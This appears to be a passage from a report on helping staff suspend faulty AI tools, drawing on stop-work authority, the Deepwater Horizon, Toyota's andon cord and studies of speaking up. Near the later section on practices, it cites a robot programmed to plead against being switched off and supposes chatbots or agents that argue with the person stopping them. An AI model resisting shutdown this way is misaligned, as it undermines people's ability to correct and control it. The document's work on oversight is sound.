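| Notice | A man is lying at the bottom | One score looks odd |
| See it as an emergency | He might be drunk | The score might be right |
| Take responsibility | Station staff will come | The software team must know already |
| Know what to do | Press the red button | Find out who can suspend the tool |
| Act | Press it in front of strangers | Accept a backlog and possible blame |

The two riders seem to have failed at the fourth step, which is the easiest to fix. The transit authority's campaign addressed it by using station screens to show riders where the buttons are, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. In June, passers-by pressed the stop button when an escalator caught another person's clothing, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that the person was unhurt. In the July accident at Davis, the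 person who pressed the button was just ahead of the trapped rider, who escaped with a hand injury, WHDH (2026) reports.

People may have learned the campaign's lesson from news coverage of the death, and the person ahead in July was much closer than most of those who passed McCluskey. Still, telling people exactly what to press takes very little effort. An organisation can do the same by using the screen where staff see an AI tool's output to show the name and number of the person who can suspend it.

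Staff who use an AI tool are more likely than the riders to fail at the earlier steps. Each caseworker sees only their own cases, so ten people may each notice one strange score and dismiss it. They need a shared list of odd results, and one person on each shift whose job is to read it.

### Stop-work authority and the Deepwater Horizon

Stop-work authority is a rule, common in hazardous industries, that lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. A commentary from IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, describes the usual sequence, in which the worker stops the job and notifies a supervisor, someone corrects the danger, and work resumes. Roads & Bridges' *Stopping Work is a Leadership Skill* argues that workers should not need permission to stop, because having to ask weakens the authority.

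Such a rule can exist for years without anyone using it. The IRMI commentator met a construction safety manager who credited the policy with improving his company's safety record, though he had introduced it about ten years earlier and could not recall a single stop. He said the policy had led workers to talk to one another about safety, which may have prevented accidents, but he had only anecdotes to support this.

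The best-documented failure of stop-work authority occurred on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose explosion led to the 2010 moratorium. The rig's owner, Transocean, required every employee to stop an operation when necessary to prevent an incident. On 20 April the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold. Two pipes showed different pressures, a serious warning sign. The crew discussed the difference, ran a second test, and accepted an explanation that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 p.m. they decided that the cement was sound. The rig exploded two hours later, killing eleven men.

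Bromwich (2011) told Congress in *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* that the official investigators had identified several reasons the crew could have given for stopping work that day, but nobody did so. The investigators called this a contributing cause of the blowout. They also found no evidence that the crew members knew of the multiple anomalies of the final two days, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety*. Some had seen the odd pressure reading but explained it away, and a worker who thinks a test has succeeded has no reason to stop.

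The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) gives more weight to this lack of understanding than to fear. Most frontline workers on the rig had reported that they were comfortable identifying hazards. Their supervisors were less sure, and one said "they don't know what they don't know". Staff asked whether they would recognise a failing AI system are likely to answer as confidently as the rig workers did.

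Money and schedule may have mattered too. The well was more than $58 million over budget. EHS Today reports that when a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run on the day of the explosion, a BP team leader replied that "we will never know if your million dollar flush run was needed". People never learn whether most precautions were needed, including most early suspensions of an AI system. A manager who answers this way teaches staff to suggest fewer precautions.

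American rules adopted after the Deepwater Horizon disaster let workers stop an offshore job that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. One designated person on each facility decides when work may resume. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers this a weak substitute for involving workers in safety planning. It also notes that the rules require operators to consult only their own employees, although 118 of the 126 crew members on the Deepwater Horizon were contractors. It prefers the approach in Britain and Norway, where offshore workers elect safety representatives. British representatives can investigate hazards and report unsafe work to the regulator if managers do nothing.

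An organisation that uses AI can adopt the idea of an elected representative, and it should include outsourced staff in both the vote and the training. In the training, it can give people twenty real outputs from the system, some of them wrong, and ask which ones they would act on.

### How the andon cord works

Toyota instead made stopping the assembly line a routine way to ask for help. When a worker pulls a cord running along the line, a board called the andon lights up. Jeffrey Liker describes the system in *The Toyota Way* (2004).

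| Moment | What happens |
|---|---|
| A worker sees a problem and pulls the cord | A light shows which workstation needs help, and the line keeps moving |
| The next 15 to 30 seconds | The team leader comes to the workstation |
| The leader solves the problem in time | The leader cancels the signal, and the line never stops |
| The car reaches the end of the workstation first | That section of the line stops automatically |
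| The next few minutes | Other sections keep working on the cars stored between them |

The worker who pulled the cord explains the problem and goes back to work once the leader has dealt with it. Pulling the cord is part of the job and isn't treated as a fault. Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), reports that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

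These numbers help explain why people use the cord. Most pulls cause almost no disruption, and a leader is close enough to arrive within seconds. The worker also doesn't have to be sure, or to decide whether the problem justifies a stop, because the line stops only if the leader can't resolve it in time.

The history of a California car plant suggests that the system matters more than the individuals. General Motors closed the plant in 1982 and reopened it with Toyota two years later. Paul Adler, in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), reports that about 85% of the reopened plant's first production workers had worked there under General Motors. The old plant had been notorious for poor quality and bad labour relations, but the new one soon built cars about as well as Toyota's plants in Japan. However, the cord was only one of many changes. The workers had also lived through a closure, and the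 new management had promised to avoid layoffs.

The most useful feature to copy is the automatic stop. In most offices, an AI tool keeps running when a complaint about it goes unanswered. A benefits agency could instead let any caseworker raise a flag that puts the decision on hold and alerts a named supervisor. If the supervisor doesn't respond within 30 minutes, the tool stops issuing decisions for that team, and the caseworkers switch to the manual process. Stopping the tool for only one team limits the disruption, as Toyota does by dividing its line into sections.

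The comparison has limits. A loose bolt is visible and a leader can usually fix it on the spot, but nobody can find out in 30 seconds why a model has scored one patient too low. To keep the tool running, a supervisor could also clear every flag without reading it, so someone else should reopen a sample of the cleared flags each month.

### What studies of real stops have found

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is the most detailed study of everyday stopping. One of the researchers spent three months at a water company, riding along with six repair crews made up of ten operators. Stopping was common. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and at least one job stopped on more than half of the days observed.

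The operators rarely thought of stopping as a safety decision. They stopped because another crew had better equipment, the job needed more people, or it would outlast their shift. They didn't have to justify themselves, and the dispatchers expected some jobs to come back. They were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free.

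Written procedures seldom led crews to stop work. Crews filled in checklists before hazardous tasks, and all but one said that at least one list they had used that day contained items they considered impossible. Stopping would not have helped, because the next crew would have faced the same list. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist, when an operator realised that a job was inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. The operator remembered the rule without opening the list. So a rule had an effect when following it led to a safer way of doing the job.

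The study covers only a handful of crews at one company. It counts every job that a crew did not finish as planned, and most of these involved no serious danger. Handing a leaking pipe to a better-equipped colleague takes much less courage than switching off software that a director has just bought. The study does strengthen the case for a fallback, because people stop more easily when they can pass the work on. A caseworker who can send a doubtful case to a manual queue with one click will probably do so often, and a sudden rise in those transfers could trigger the suspension of the whole tool.

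Other studies disagree about formal schemes. For the master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people from hazardous industries in western Canada. They described paperwork and possible reprimands after a formal stop, and Greenshields concluded that a quiet word with a colleague works better. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) used focus groups and found that stopping depends on circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary of the results, participants saw some value in a formal policy because it gave them something to point to when they stopped.

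Six interviews are too few to show that formal schemes fail in general. The advice to rely on a quiet word also suits AI poorly. A quiet word can get a colleague out of the path of a crane, but a colleague warned about a scoring tool usually can't switch it off, and the conversation leaves no record for anyone who can. The thesis does support keeping the paperwork short. If a stop takes one minute and the report afterwards takes two hours, tired staff will avoid both.

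The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) draws on a larger sample, a survey of 2,340 pilots about unstable landing approaches, which pilots are supposed to break off but seldom do. Pilots who had carried on to land reported less awareness of the risks and less discussion in the cockpit than pilots who had broken off the approach. Many also thought the official limits were unrealistic. The pilots were recalling past flights, and those who had landed safely may have remembered the approach as less dangerous than it was. Even so, the answers suggest testing a trigger with the people who will have to obey it, since they are likely to ignore one they think is unrealistic.

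### Psychological safety and just culture

Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team expect that they can admit a mistake or question a decision without being humiliated. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and the teams that did this performed better.

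Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples totalling more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety is associated with more information sharing and learning. Most of the underlying studies are surveys, which can't easily show cause and effect, and teams may feel safer because they are doing well. A team can also feel safe and still miss the danger, as the confident answers from the Deepwater Horizon suggest.

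Just culture is the idea, developed by the psychologist James Reason and the safety consultant David Marx among others, that after a mistake an organisation should support people who made honest errors, coach those who took risky shortcuts, and discipline only those who consciously disregarded a serious danger. Reviewers often ask whether a competent colleague with the same information might have done the same. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next mistake.

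Denmark's protection for air traffic controllers led to far more reports, but there is less evidence that an employer can get the same effect by announcing a policy. Marc Edwards (2018) surveyed 270 American hospitals, most of which had adopted just culture, and did not find that staff at those hospitals saw the response to error as less punitive than staff elsewhere did. Unlike the Danish controllers, who had legal protection, hospital staff had to trust their managers to decide fairly which errors to punish.

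The same test should apply to people who stop an AI system and people who leave it on. If a nurse suspends a triage tool on reasonable evidence and the tool turns out to be sound, the nurse has done the job properly. A manager who protects a quarterly target by ignoring a trigger for suspension has consciously disregarded a danger, and just culture does not excuse that.

### Five practices for organisations that use AI

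Almost everything that hazardous industries recommend is untested for suspending AI systems.

| Practice | Main evidence | Tested for suspending AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced drills | Long use in aviation, medicine and emergency services | No known test |
| Thanks for needless stops | Toyota's practice and safety professionals' advice | No known test |
| Blame-free review | Reporting schemes in aviation | No known test |
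| Leaders who stop something themselves | Mostly opinion | No known test |
| Rehearsed wording | Medical simulations, with mixed results | No known test |

Researchers have tested a related behaviour, which is whether people reject wrong advice from an automated system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Expertise alone therefore doesn't ensure that people will notice a faulty system. Bahner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 engineering students an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

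In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues (2018), people had to decide whether to switch off a small robot programmed to plead against it. Of the 43 who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. Neither choice would have harmed anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a harmful system. Still, it is a reason for the training to cover any chatbot or agent that can argue with the person stopping it.

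A useful drill tests the decision to suspend a tool as well as the means of doing so. In the earlier hospital example, an auditor could hand the senior nurse a card one quiet night saying that two patients have gone to intensive care after low scores. The nurse should do what the rules require, including actually suspending the tool and starting the manual scale. The auditor does not warn the nurse, but does warn the clinical safety officer, who can end the drill if real patients need the staff.

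Later drills can add pressure to keep the system running. The supplier's helpdesk might insist that the fault is already fixed, or a senior doctor might ask the nurse to wait until morning. Some drills should instead test whether the nurse would wrongly stop the system because of a message from an impostor. Auditors should never plant false scores in the records of real patients.

Someone who stops a system should be thanked before anybody knows whether the stop was necessary, so that the thanks can't depend on the result. A safety specialist quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says stop-work authority has to come with immunity from all negative consequences. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* recommends recognising employees and frequently publishing examples of good stops. Those examples should include stops that turned out to be unnecessary. A cash prize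 for each stop would be a mistake, because it would encourage people to find trivial reasons to stop.

After a stop, reviewers should first establish what the person who stopped the system could see at the time, before anyone reveals the cause. They should ask what made the decision hard and what would have made it faster. They should also look for people who considered stopping the system earlier but held back, because those people know the most about the obstacles. If the review uncovers possible misconduct, a separate investigation should deal with it, or staff will expect every later review to put them on trial.

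Directors can show support for stopping by suspending a tool they bought themselves, for example when its monitoring fails, and telling staff what was lost and why it was worth it. This is more convincing than a speech because the director bears some of the loss. A staged stop with no real reason would probably have the opposite effect. Managers can also show support in smaller ways, such as adjusting a deadline after a stop without complaining.

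**Wording.** People under pressure often hint at a problem instead of naming it, so the words they rehearse should include the action, the reason and the next step: "I am suspending the triage tool because two patients had dangerously low scores. Please use the manual scale. I am calling the safety officer now." The speaker announces the suspension instead of asking about it, so a senior colleague has no question to answer with "let's wait".

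Evidence from operating rooms suggests that wording alone will not be enough. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists to challenge a doubtful decision twice before taking further action, and the trainees spoke up more in a second simulation. But in a randomised experiment with 71 qualified anaesthetists, Raemer and colleagues (2016) found that a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference. Havinga and colleagues note that assertiveness training in aviation has made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but the wider training programmes have not been found to improve safety. Managers should therefore also rehearse their reply to a challenge, which can be as short as "Thank you. What do you need?"

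### Measures, and how people can game them

An organisation can check whether people have adopted these practices by measuring what they do, but each measure is easy to distort once a manager's bonus depends on it.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stops per year | Record restarts and maintenance as stops | Read the reason for each stop |
| Share judged needless | Relabel needless stops, or wait for certainty | Have an outsider classify them |
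| Time to stop in drills | Tip off staff, or start the clock late | Choose the time and shift at random |
| Later careers of those who stopped | Promote one person for show | Follow everyone, including contractors |

A year without stops may mean that staff are unwilling to stop a system, or only that few serious faults occurred. Suppose a system develops two serious faults a year on average, and staff would stop it for 60% of them. They would average 1.2 justified stops a year, but about 30% of years would still pass without any. Three years in a row without one would be much more suspicious, because the probability is only about 3%. A high count is also ambiguous, since it may reflect more faults or a greater willingness to act on them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson found that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, apparently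 because their nurses were more willing to report them.

The share of needless stops should often be high. In the benefits example, if staff stop the software ten times and are right twice, the ten stops cost €2 million at €200,000 each, and the two justified ones prevent €10 million of harm. The stops are well worth it even though 80% were needless. The agency would break even if only one stop in 25 was right, which is its 4% threshold. A share of needless stops close to zero would suggest that people are waiting for proof, and a share above 96% that the triggers are too sensitive.

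Auditors should measure the time to stop from the first sign of trouble until the manual fallback is working. On the Deepwater Horizon, 12 minutes passed between the high-gas alarms and the general alarm, because the system did not sound the general alarm automatically and the crew seem to have had too little training. Measuring from the general alarm would have missed that delay. Auditors should also record separately how long people took to notice the problem, decide to stop, switch the system off and start the fallback, because each delay needs a different remedy.

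A good record in drills doesn't prove that a team would reliably stop a harmful system. A team that would stop the system in only 74% of cases still has about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row. People also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If real suspensions take much longer than drills, the drills are probably too easy or staff know when to expect them.

To check whether stopping a system harms people's careers, the auditor can compare appraisals, pay and departures in the same way as for people who report harm, but should look separately at those whose stops proved needless. If an organisation promotes only the people who turned out to be right, everyone else learns to wait until they are certain. The auditor should also ask colleagues what they think happened to the last person who stopped a system. If they believe that person lost a promotion because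 of it, they will hesitate even if the personnel file shows otherwise.
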